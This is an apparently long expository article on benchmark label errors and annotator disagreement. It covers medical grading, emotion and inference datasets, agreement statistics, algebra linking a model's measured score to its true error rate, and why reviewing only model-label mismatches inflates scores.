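GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% on OpenAI's measure. Even a grader with better judgment than the physicians could not score much higher, because it would have to contradict one of them whenever two disagreed.

When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusually harsh or lenient physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few outliers did not cause the disagreement. Missing information or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer conversations might reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing information and ambiguous wording explain only about 3%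 of the variation.

### Labels that missed most of the errors

Annotators can overlook most of the errors in a long reply when they have to find them themselves. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied 541 chatbot replies to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers first checked the replies section by section. GPT-5 then searched the same replies for factual errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers separately reviewed 834 sections. On nearly all of these, the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

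On average, a first-pass annotator had caught only about a fifth of the errors in the final labels. Among the sections on which the first-pass annotators were unanimous, only six were labeled as containing an error. GPT-5 found five of them, but it reported so many others that only 2% of its reports matched the labels, which made it look like a source of false alarms. After the medical experts' review, 90% of its reports matched the labels, and the figure was the same after the fact-checkers' review.

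The 90% figure is probably somewhat too high. The reviewers read GPT-5's comments before making their final decisions, and a convincing but mistaken comment could have swayed them. GPT-5's reports also helped determine which sections were reviewed again, so most errors that both it and the annotators missed stayed out of the labels. GPT-5 did worse in new runs, whose reports nobody had reviewed.

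The reviewers did not always agree either. Two medical experts who saw the same disputed section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. In 12% of their judgments, the medical experts said they needed to do more research. Cecil and Freedman therefore advise against treating any single review as the final truth.

A similar pattern appeared in MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers with expert labels. GPT-5 flagged possible errors that the original annotators had not marked, and medical experts confirmed 78% of those they reviewed. Some of these errors were minor or arguably outside MedExpert's scope, but one concerned how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus.

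### The 107 exam questions that twelve models missed

Exam questions avoid some of these problems because each has a single answer on record. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve matched the answer key on 1,448 questions, and all twelve differed from it on 107 (3.5%). On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same answer.

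Only 12 of the 107 come from the 1,273 questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Another 48 come from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exam questions, some of which have garbled answer options. PubMedQA contributes 42, where the task is to judge whether a published study supports a claim and answer yes, no or maybe. One question is whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday abilities, is adequate on its own for measuring stroke patients' recovery. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Other disputes are about whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". Human experts match PubMedQA's key only 78% of the time, so a mismatch is weak evidence that a model is wrong.

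Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that the 107 questions deserve review but do not call them proven errors. No clinicians checked the answer keys, but the researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine them. It judged 65 of the 107 (61%) to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. For comparison, it faulted 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models had disagreed with one another. Removing these 125 questions did not change the models' ranking.

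The contrast between 61% and 13% suggests that questions missed by every model are a good place to look for bad keys. But Claude Opus 5.5 is only one more model, and it may have learned the same mistakes as the other twelve. Better evidence should be available for some questions. The original exam papers may show what the garbled options should have been, and specialists could reread the studies behind the PubMedQA questions. If a question describes an invented patient, however, no biopsy or follow-up is possible, so reviewers would have to rely on textbooks, clinical guidelines and one another's judgment.

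## Inference, emotion and toxicity labels: when people disagree without error

People who disagree about the tone of a comment may have no fact to settle the matter, whereas doctors who disagree about a mammogram assume that the woman either has cancer or doesn't. Five annotators labeled the emotions in a Reddit comment that read, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the fifth approval and desire.

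The comment comes from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), in which 82 people labeled 58,009 comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". The version used to train and test the paper's models includes only labels that at least two annotators chose. As Kucharski points out in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, this comment's gold label is therefore "approval", which three of the five annotators did not choose.

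### What a vote throws away

The five annotators agreed on more than the gold label suggests. All their choices are positive emotions, but they spread their votes over seven of them, and only approval got two. A vote among near-synonyms can hide what everyone shares. (One of Kucharski's readers, though, sensed mostly annoyance.)

Three annotators rated each comment, and two more joined if no two of the first three had chosen the same emotion. At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. The best-supported label therefore had just two votes for almost two-thirds of the comments.

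A small panel's majority vote can also depend on who happened to be on it. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five will still vote "not toxic" about 32% of the time.

Kucharski compared individual GoEmotions annotators with the consensus and found that they generally matched it poorly, as measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and extra labels. A model that Demszky and colleagues had trained on the consensus labels scored 0.46, higher than 87% of the annotators. The model had learned from thousands of examples which labels tend to pass the two-vote rule, while the annotators were only giving their own opinions, so its higher score doesn't mean that it understood emotions better than they did.

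Demszky and colleagues released all the individual ratings, but researchers still use the combined labels. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, uses the 36,308 training comments with exactly one combined label.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, which came up earlier with MMLU's reviewers, corrects for this:

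κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is negative when p_o is less than p_e.

Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 comments:

| | Ben: toxic | Ben: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: toxic | 10 | 10 |
| Ana: not toxic | 10 | 70 |

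The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 comments, so p_o is 0.80. Each calls 20% of the comments toxic, so by chance both would say "toxic" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "not toxic" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). That makes p_e 0.68 and kappa (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

If they had instead agreed on 40 toxic and 40 harmless comments, they would still agree on 80 out of 100, but p_e would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. When one label dominates, kappa can be low even though agreement is high, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists among the known paradoxes of agreement statistics.

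In GoEmotions, kappa ranges from 0.75 for gratitude down to 0.10 for grief. Words such as "thanks" signal gratitude, but few words reliably signal grief. Rarity alone does not explain the low values, since the rare label fear has a kappa of 0.39 and the common label annoyance has a kappa of 0.19.

A low kappa does not show why people disagree. Ana and Ben's 20 disagreements could be slips they made because they were tired, or Ana may always object to swearing between friends and Ben to polite contempt. Either explanation would produce the same table and kappa. To find out which is true, someone would have to ask for their reasons or ask them to label the same items again, since people usually repeat an opinion but seldom repeat a random slip.

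### Does one sentence imply another?

Several studies have gathered this kind of evidence for natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Benchmark makers count the second sentence as following if a typical person who read the first would infer that the second is most likely true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) discusses this standard, which is looser than that of formal logic, where the second sentence must be true in every possible situation in which the first is true. Under the looser standard, the right label depends on what readers infer, so if they disagree, there may be no typical inference to report.

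Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 people to rate each of 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After dropping unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They reasoned that if the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would scatter around one value in a bell curve. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one with a mixture of bell curves whose number was chosen to fit the ratings. Then they checked which model better predicted the set-aside ratings.

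Most pairs needed only one curve, but 20% had a substantial second cluster. When the mixture had extra clusters, they usually helped to predict the new ratings too. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

In a further experiment, ratings varied more when people saw more context, with the least variation for two words, more for two sentences, and the most for a whole paragraph. For example, people generally agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group thought it ruled out picnicking and a smaller group still thought it left the question open. Longer texts take more effort, which could explain more widely scattered ratings but not separate clusters of ratings. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also reports that human coders disagree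 more about longer texts.

A second cluster that reappears among new ratings rules out random carelessness. It does not rule out a mistake that many people share.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) went further in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* and built ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. They took 3,113 of the items from two inference benchmarks, SNLI and MNLI, selecting those for which only three of the five original annotators had chosen the gold label. To exclude careless workers but keep those with unusual opinions, they mixed in check items on which more than 95% of people agree and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of those right.

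| First sentence | Second sentence | Original five labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sunrise, someone glides along under a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. | She is listening to music. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
| A man's hands are cocking a pair of pistols. | He is preparing to fire. | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

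The new majority label differed from the old gold label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues had picked items with low agreement, so these changes affect only about 4% of the full SNLI set and 5% of the full MNLI set.

The original label for the headphones item was wrong as a report of what most people would say. The seven people who still chose "entailment" may have made mistakes, since workers missed about 8% of the check items. But an error rate that low could not produce the even split on the parachute item. A model that answers "neutral" to the parachute item is marked wrong, although half the people agree with it.

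### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate differences. Four annotators labeled 500 ChaosNLI items, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still endorses their own reason.

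One item pairs a sentence saying that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece with a second saying that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators gave it all three labels. In the second round, nobody defended "entailment", not even the person who had chosen it. "Neutral" remained valid because the first sentence gives only a minimum price. The annotator who had chosen "contradiction" because the price was in cents withdrew the label, although two of the others found that reason acceptable. The researchers' rule counts "contradiction" as an error here, but a rule based on the other annotators' judgments would have kept it.

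By the researchers' rule, 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can be used with several annotators. The items still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each, so much of the disagreement was not error by this test. The test is imperfect, since people may stand by a mistake or give up a sound opinion after reading arguments against it. The error rate would probably be lower for ordinary items, since these were chosen because people disagreed about them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses the same data as a case study because the second round allows separate estimates of item difficulty and consistent differences between annotators.

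Counting votes was a worse way to find the errors than having annotators judge the reasons given for each label. The top 100 labels included 35 errors when ranked by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them, and 47 when ranked by how little the other three annotators supported the reasons. GPT-4 was also shown the reasons, and its top 100 included 46 errors, but its ranking as a whole was less accurate. A random top 100 would have included about 15.

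### Can models predict the spread of labels?

In 2020, the best models were right about 90% of the time on the ChaosNLI items with the most human agreement and about 50% of the time on those with the least. Nie and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for each label with the share of people who chose it. On the MNLI items, no model came closer to the human distribution than a guess that gave every label the same probability, while a second group of 100 people came far closer.

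*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on inference, irony, sarcasm and paraphrase that scored teams on predicting the distribution of labels or each annotator's label, rather than the majority label. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that language models could predict individual annotators' labels from examples, and that pooling these predictions gave competitive estimates of the distribution.

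*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports less success with a method in which one model proposed several distributions and a second model chose the one whose reasoning it scored as most correct. Perhaps checking each step for correctness helps little when a question has no single correct answer.

Language models also tend to vary less than people do. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an attempt to make models imitate particular experts by giving them the experts' writing and dissertations, but the models' answers hardly varied. Models from different companies differed more. Where three such models disagreed, their majority answer was less likely to match the experts' label.

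*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that several models' answers varied more across prompts on texts that human coders had disagreed about, though Mistral's model did the opposite. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes another recent study as finding that the spread of models' labels only partly matches the spread of people's. For emotions, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) states its result in its title. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful hint that an item is difficult or divisive, but it can't yet replace asking people.

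### Toxicity scores and the people behind the majority

Scoring a model against majority labels can overstate how often people agree with it. Suppose five people label each comment as toxic or not, and a model matches every majority label, so its measured accuracy is 100%. If the five were unanimous on 70% of the comments and split three to two on the rest, the model agrees with the average annotator only 88% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6), which is the highest rate possible for a model that gives one answer per comment.

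*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon et al., 2021) examined this gap by scoring models against each annotator's stable opinion instead of the majority label. This method doesn't penalize a model for an annotator's mistakes, but still counts the model as wrong when it contradicts what the annotator really thinks. According to *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023), the study found that the usual scores often overstate how well models detect toxicity and misinformation.

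Labels also depend on who assigns them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as annotators of BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found that any two of them gave different labels to 10% to 20% of the items. Earlier studies had found that people disagree with each other even more than models do on such tasks, so a new group of human annotators might change at least as many labels.

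### Keeping every label

Cabitza and colleagues want to preserve disagreement among raters instead of settling it by vote, a position they call perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers collect many opinions but may still combine them into one label. In the strong version, they keep all the labels and use them to train and score models. Cabitza and colleagues object to voting, among other things, because the majority label may represent hardly anyone. In an emotion study they cite, the raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average.

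Keeping each annotator's labels separate also lets researchers look for groups of annotators who think alike, as some have done with hate speech. A developer can then ask which group's opinion a model follows.

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) list the drawbacks of perspectivism in an earlier version of the paper. It requires more annotators (they suggest at least 12 for a question with two options), many training methods expect a single label, and scoring is harder without a unique answer. They acknowledge that some unusual labels come from inattention, and they consider it an open problem to separate these from real differences of view. Keeping every first-round label in VariErr, for example, would have meant keeping the 15% that the annotators themselves no longer defended.

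Basile and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from nearly objective to highly subjective and recommend choosing a method based on where a task falls. But agreement is an uncertain guide to a task's position. They cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, where graders presumably disagree more because the task is difficult than because their tastes differ.

### Constructed labels can still be wrong

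Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue more broadly in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that all labels depend on people's decisions about what to observe, which categories to use and who assigns them. In one of their examples, a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74% accuracy. When researchers merged the types into five broader ones and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on what mission planners need to know to land a rover.

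GoEmotions shows a similar effect. F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.69 when Demszky and colleagues merged the emotions into positive, negative and ambiguous groups and kept "neutral" separate.

Högberg and colleagues therefore propose the term "situated reliability", meaning reliability in a particular context, and recommend testing models against several sets of labels for the same problem. This is good advice, and it means nobody should call a model 92% reliable without saying what it sorted and into which categories.

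A label can still be objectively wrong when people devised the categories or the questions. People chose to divide snakes into venomous and harmless ones, and they chose which snakes to photograph, but a viper labeled "harmless" is still venomous. People also wrote the GSM8K problem about four girls raising money for a carnival, but its answer of $2,280 is wrong because of a mistake in addition. Similarly, a radiologist's label of "normal" is wrong if the patient's scan shows a tumor.

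Some of Högberg and colleagues' own examples depend on this distinction. One catalog of Martian craters counted a crater as fresh only if images showed the spot before and after the impact. They note that the catalog therefore probably labeled some "genuinely fresh" impacts "not fresh". This criticism makes sense only if a crater's age does not depend on the catalog.

In another example, a widely used mushroom dataset labels species of unknown edibility as poisonous. Some of these species may be safe to eat. For those, the label would be false as a description but may still be sensible as a warning.

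### What a reliable model would have to match

We can say a model is right and the label wrong only if something other than the label determines the correct answer. Kucharski contrasts emotion labels with a livestock competition that Francis Galton described in 1907. Hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average guess was 1,197 pounds. The guesses differed, but they could be checked by weighing the ox, which came to 1,198 pounds.

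The label for the comment about September could be judged by what the writer felt or by how readers understand the words, though nobody asked the writer. If readers are the standard and they disagree, neither "gratitude" nor "approval" is the one correct answer, so a model that answers "gratitude" has not corrected an error in the gold label. Overriding the label would make no sense until someone decided whether it should represent the writer's feeling or readers' interpretations.

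Kucharski suggests three possible targets: a particular expert's judgments, the result of a fixed rule for combining opinions, or the full distribution of opinions. With any of these, a model can again be wrong, but what it is wrong about depends on the target. Under the two-vote rule, a model that answers "gratitude" is wrong about the result of the vote, but not necessarily about the writer.

The measures the LeWiDi competition uses to score predicted label distributions include the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of each label. People split evenly between "entailment" and "neutral" on the parachute item. A model that is certain of "entailment" is off by 0.5 on each label, for a total distance of 1. A model that gives "entailment" 55% and "neutral" 45% has a distance of 0.1. Both would be correct if scored against the gold label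 "entailment".

Even a particularist, who starts from known cases, can accept this approach. They would start from the fact that 50 of 100 people chose "neutral", which is much easier to establish than that "neutral" is correct.

Estimating a distribution takes many labels. If people are evenly split, the standard error of the estimated share is 5 percentage points with 100 annotators and 22 points with five. Removing errors first, as in VariErr, also helps, because otherwise a model would have to reproduce them to get a perfect score.

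Someone also has to decide which people to ask. The annotators who labeled Reddit comments for GoEmotions were all native English speakers from India, while Reddit's users are disproportionately young men. A model could match the annotators perfectly and still misjudge how the users would read the same comments. A forum that wants to filter toxic posts could measure how often a model agrees with its moderators, or with the members whom the posts target. The same model may score quite differently depending on the group, so the forum would have to choose between them before it could call the model reliable.

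## What a disagreement between model and label shows

Readers who disagree about the tone of a Reddit comment may have no fact to settle it, but a word problem about carnival money has one correct total. For questions with one correct answer, some simple algebra shows what can be learned from a disagreement between model and label. It uses three rates:

- e, the label error rate, is the share of questions whose gold label is wrong;
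- m, the model's true error rate, is the share of questions it answers incorrectly;
- d, the disagreement rate, is the share of questions on which the model's answer differs from the label.

A benchmark score reveals only d, because measured accuracy is 1 − d.

### How far label errors can move a score

Two observations limit m:

1. If the model and the label differ, at least one of them is wrong. So d is at most m + e, and m is at least d − e.
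2. If the model is wrong, either its answer differs from the label or the label is wrong too. So m is at most d + e.

The true error rate therefore lies between d − e and d + e, and it must also lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model matches 920 of 1,000 labels and 60 of the labels are wrong, so the disagreement rate d is 8% and the label error rate e is 6%. At best, the model answers all 60 mislabeled items correctly, so it makes errors only in the other 20 mismatches, an error rate of 2%. At worst, it is wrong in all 80 mismatches and repeats all 60 wrong labels, which makes 140 errors, an error rate of 14%.

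A wrong label can also shift the gap between two models by two questions, because it can mark one model's wrong answer correct and the other's correct answer wrong. Suppose a second model matches 840 labels, but 60 of its 160 mismatches are correct answers to the mislabeled questions. It made 100 errors, while the first model may have made 140, so the second could be better despite scoring eight percentage points lower. In general, a lead of less than 2e, here 12 points, does not prove which model is more accurate. At the average label error rate of 3.3% that Northcutt and colleagues estimated, the threshold would be 6.6 points. They add that practitioners' own data are often noisier than benchmarks.

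These are worst cases, because wrong labels don't affect a comparison between two models that respond to them in the same way. The comparison is most likely to mislead when only one model has learned the labelers' habits, as EVA-02 apparently had on ImageNet.

One further assumption narrows the range. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) assume in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that when the label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. The model then gains fewer points by repeating wrong labels than it loses by giving correct answers that contradict them, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its score. In the example, m would be between 2% and 8%.

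Xu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy. If each annotator is no less likely to be right when another is right, the limit is the square root of the average agreement between annotators. For a large group whose members agree 81% of the time, that is 90%. A model that matches the group's combined labels 92% of the time would then be more accurate than the average member. Using this method, they concluded that some models were probably already more accurate than the average annotator at judging sentiment and natural language inference. But the proof assumes that every item has one correct answer, and some inference items, like the one about the parachute, may have none.

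### Who is right when they disagree

Let x be the share of questions on which the model is right and the label wrong, y the share on which the label is right and the model wrong, and w the share on which both are wrong. Then:

m = y + w

e = x + w

Subtracting the second line from the first gives m − e = y − x, so x is larger than y exactly when m is smaller than e. In other words, the model is right in more of the disagreements than the label is exactly when the model makes fewer errors overall. This holds whether or not their errors are independent, because w cancels out.

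How many disagreements the model wins does depend on how the errors overlap. Assume that the errors are independent and that, when both are wrong, they never give the same wrong answer. Then x = e(1 − m), y = m(1 − e) and w = em, and the three add up to d. With 10,000 questions and a label error rate of 5%, the results are:

| Model's true error rate | Disagreements | Model right | Label right | Both wrong |
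|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,350 | 350 (10%) | 2,850 (85%) | 150 (4%) |
| 5% | 975 | 475 (49%) | 475 (49%) | 25 (3%) |
| 2% | 690 | 490 (71%) | 190 (28%) | 10 (1%) |

The best model in the table correctly contradicts 490 wrong labels, not many more than the weakest model's 350. The big change is in false alarms, which fall from 2,850 to 190. This is why disagreements on FrontierMath and SWE-bench said little about the labels until models became good at the tasks. (A failure screen keeps only disagreements, so it also collects wrong labels.)

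The label error rate matters just as much. In the MMLU recheck, 33 of 100 virology questions had a wrong answer key, compared with none of 100 philosophy questions. Under the same assumptions, a model with a true error rate of 10% in both subjects would be right in about 75% of the virology disagreements and in almost none of the philosophy ones.

All this requires knowing m, which the test was supposed to measure. m cannot be calculated from the disagreement rate, because swapping the error rates of the model and the key leaves that rate unchanged. A disagreement rate of 6.9% could equally come from a model with 2% errors and a key with 5%, or from the reverse. The model would be right in 71% of the disagreements in the first case and 28% in the second. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, similarly warns in its guidance on diagnostic tests that poor agreement may mean the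 new test is better or worse than the old one, and that statistics alone cannot show which.

### Where the missing number can come from

Evidence from outside the comparison can distinguish the model's errors from the labels' errors. One way to get it is to have people relabel a random sample of all the questions, more carefully than the original labelers did and without relying on the model's answers. Comparing the model's answers with the new labels gives an estimate of m, and comparing the old labels with the new ones gives an estimate of e. MMLU-Redux sampled questions at random within each subject, so it could estimate e for the whole benchmark.

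Patients' later outcomes and computer-checked proofs can also supply this evidence, but researchers need them for a representative set of questions to get an overall error rate. If researchers have proofs only for the problems a model solved, they learn little about the rest.

The sample also has to be large enough. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, describes a recheck of 40 scoring decisions that found no disagreement. The true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%, because at that rate 40 clean results would happen about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n clean checks is 3/n, so ruling out an error rate above 0.5% takes about 600 clean checks. The second opinion in that study also came from another model, so the paper calls the result agreement rather than verification.

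### Errors that model and label share

The table above assumes that the model and the label never make the same mistake. In practice, some questions are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 90% of the questions are so easy that nobody misses them, and the model and the labeler each miss the other 10% half the time, independently of each other. Each then has an overall error rate of 5%. Multiplying these rates suggests that both will miss 0.25% of the questions, but the true figure is 2.5% (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5), ten times as high. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) makes this point about people or models that sort texts into categories.

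With only two possible answers, a model and a label that are both wrong must agree. With more options, they could both be wrong and still differ, but many who miss a question choose the same tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models.

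Those two studies compare models with one another rather than with human labelers. They are relevant because researchers often use a second model to settle disagreements between a model and a label.

Models can also share errors with labels that other models produced. *False Confidence* (2026) tested a model that outlines structures in neck images, scoring its overlap with the labels from 0 to 1. On the same 76 images, the model scored 0.897 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against a related model's outlines. In a fairness audit, none of 63 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant with the experts' labels, but 11 were with the generated labels.

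When a model gives the same wrong answer as the label, the answer counts as a match and raises the model's score. Reviewers who check only disagreements will never see these errors.

### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers argued about this kind of review in the 1990s. They had to compare new chlamydia tests, which worked by copying the bacterium's DNA, with older tests that were imperfect. An imperfect standard usually makes a good new test look worse than it is. To correct for this, many researchers used discrepant analysis, in which they retested only the samples where the new and old tests differed, replaced the old result if the retest contradicted it, and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

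Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this makes the new test look too good, even if the retest is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, confirmed that the bias usually favors the new test. The FDA took up the question with its advisory panels in 1998 and later advised against the practice. Its guidance gives an example with 220 patients, whose true condition a reference standard reveals:

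| New test | Old test | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| negative | negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. A researcher using discrepant analysis would retest only the nine patients on whom they disagree, shown in the middle rows. The new test is right about eight of them, so correcting the old results raises the apparent agreement to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. The new test would also appear to detect 45 of 46 patients with the disease (97.8%), when it actually detects 44 of 51 (86.3%). Nobody retests the seven patients for whom both tests gave the same wrong result, including six whose disease both missed.

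The retest correctly shows which test is better. The new test won eight disagreements and the old one won one, so the old test must have made seven more errors. Retesting disagreements with a perfect standard reveals this difference, but not how many errors either test made. The old test made 15 errors and the new one made eight, a ratio of less than two, but someone who saw only the retests might think the new test was eight times as accurate.

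Studies continued to use discrepant resolution after it was criticized. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis*, a later study in Chinese hospitals, found 11 urine samples on which a new chlamydia test and the comparison test disagreed. DNA sequencing supported the new test on only three. The study still reported a sensitivity of 100% "after discrepant resolution".

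### Why a review of failures never lowers a score

Benchmark researchers do something similar when they recheck only the questions a model got wrong. Suppose that 920 of a model's 1,000 answers match the labels, and reviewers reopen the 80 mismatches. The model's score rises by 0.1 percentage points each time they accept its answer and stays the same when they uphold the label. The score can't fall, because they never reopen a match. Dropping a faulty question also raises the score slightly, to 920 out of 999.

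Even if the reviewers knew nothing and tossed a coin for each of the 80 disagreements, the model would have about 40 more of its 1,000 answers marked correct, raising its score to 96%. A higher score after such a review is therefore no evidence that the labels were wrong or that the reviewers judged well.

The corrected key can also be unfair to other models. If a second model matched an old label that the reviewers replaced, it loses the point, but nobody has checked whether the labels it disagreed with were wrong. A fair comparison requires reviewing every model's mismatches, and even that misses the wrong labels that all the models matched.

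Kisel and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained annotators, and OpenAI reviewed flagged SWE-bench Pro tasks. Both examined only selected cases, so neither could measure the errors among the cases left out.

### How TalkTag's score rose from 66.7% to 82.8%

*TalkTag* (Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues, June 2026) describes a model that marks grammatical errors in transcripts of children telling stories. If a child says "Yesterday I goed to school", the model should add a code for a past tense that wrongly follows the regular pattern. In a test on 687 utterances, its output matched the human annotation exactly on 643 (93.6%). But 600 of the utterances had no labeled error, so the model could match those by leaving them unchanged. Of the 87 with at least one labeled error, it matched 58 (66.7%).

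A reviewer then examined all 44 mismatches, seeing the human's and the model's versions without knowing which was which. The researchers gave the model credit if the reviewer accepted both versions or preferred the model's:

| | All utterances | Utterances with a labeled error |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 687 | 87 |
| Exact matches | 643 (93.6%) | 58 (66.7%) |
| Mismatches reviewed | 44 | 29 |
| Both versions acceptable | 20 | 11 |
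| Model's version preferred | 5 | 3 |
| Score after review | 97.2% | 82.8% |

The jump from 66.7% to 82.8% thus comes from 14 of the 29 mismatches in the smaller group. In 11 of the 14, the reviewer accepted both the model's answer and the human label, so most of the gain came from allowing a second answer rather than from correcting wrong labels. For example, "he walk" may be an error for either "he walks" or "he walked". The algebra above assumes one correct answer, so it does not apply to those 11 cases.

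Blinding kept the reviewer from favoring the model or the human annotator, but it did not correct for how cases were selected. Nobody reviewed the 643 cases where the model and the annotator agreed, so the review could only raise the model's score. If both had missed the same mistake in a child's sentence, their match would still count as a success.

Venturini and colleagues did a better check on another part of the same collection, where the model had annotated 13,637 new utterances. They reviewed all 854 to which it had added an error code and judged 83.7% of the codes correct. They also reviewed a random 2,200 of the utterances it had left unchanged and found seven probable missed errors (0.3%), which suggests about 40 among all the unchanged utterances. This review could have made the model look worse as well as better, because it included utterances in which nothing had signaled a problem.

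### Blind the reviewer and sample the agreements

Reviewers should not know which answer is the model's. They also should not know which cases are disputed, because they would then know that at least one answer is wrong. Mixing in cases where the model's answer matches the label hides which ones are disputed and also checks the matching answers. The adjudication in *Counting Under Disagreement* lacked these safeguards. The same three readers reviewed the texts they had disagreed about, with their first labels in view, and recorded no reasons. The paper says that the result is not independent of the readers.

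*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap model for grading other models' answers, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Of 990 items, a member of the team reviewed all 163 on which either model differed from the label, plus 20 on which both matched it, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, did the same review, and one of the researchers decided the 39 items on which the two reviewers differed.

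The set included 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark in which the task is to say whether given evidence supports an answer. GPT-6 Astra disagreed with 32 of the labels, and the review upheld the model's judgment on 28 of them, which raised its score from 86.7% to 98.3%. If those decisions are right, the labels contained at least 24 more errors than GPT-6 Astra made. Errors that the two share don't affect this difference.

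The 98.3% is less certain. Reviewers confirmed the labels in 18 of the 20 agreements and could not decide the other two. Only six of the 20 came from HaluEval. All six of those labels were correct, but so small a sample is compatible with an error rate as high as 39% among the agreements. Li and colleagues rightly call the corrected score "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy".

A larger sample of agreements can produce a usable estimate. The FDA suggests applying the best available standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusting for the sampling. Suppose reviewers examine all 80 disagreements on a 1,000-question test and find the model right in 48, the label right in 28 and both wrong in four. They also check 200 of the 920 agreements and find six in which the model and label are both wrong. Each sampled agreement represents 4.6 agreements, so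 the 920 probably include about 28 shared errors.

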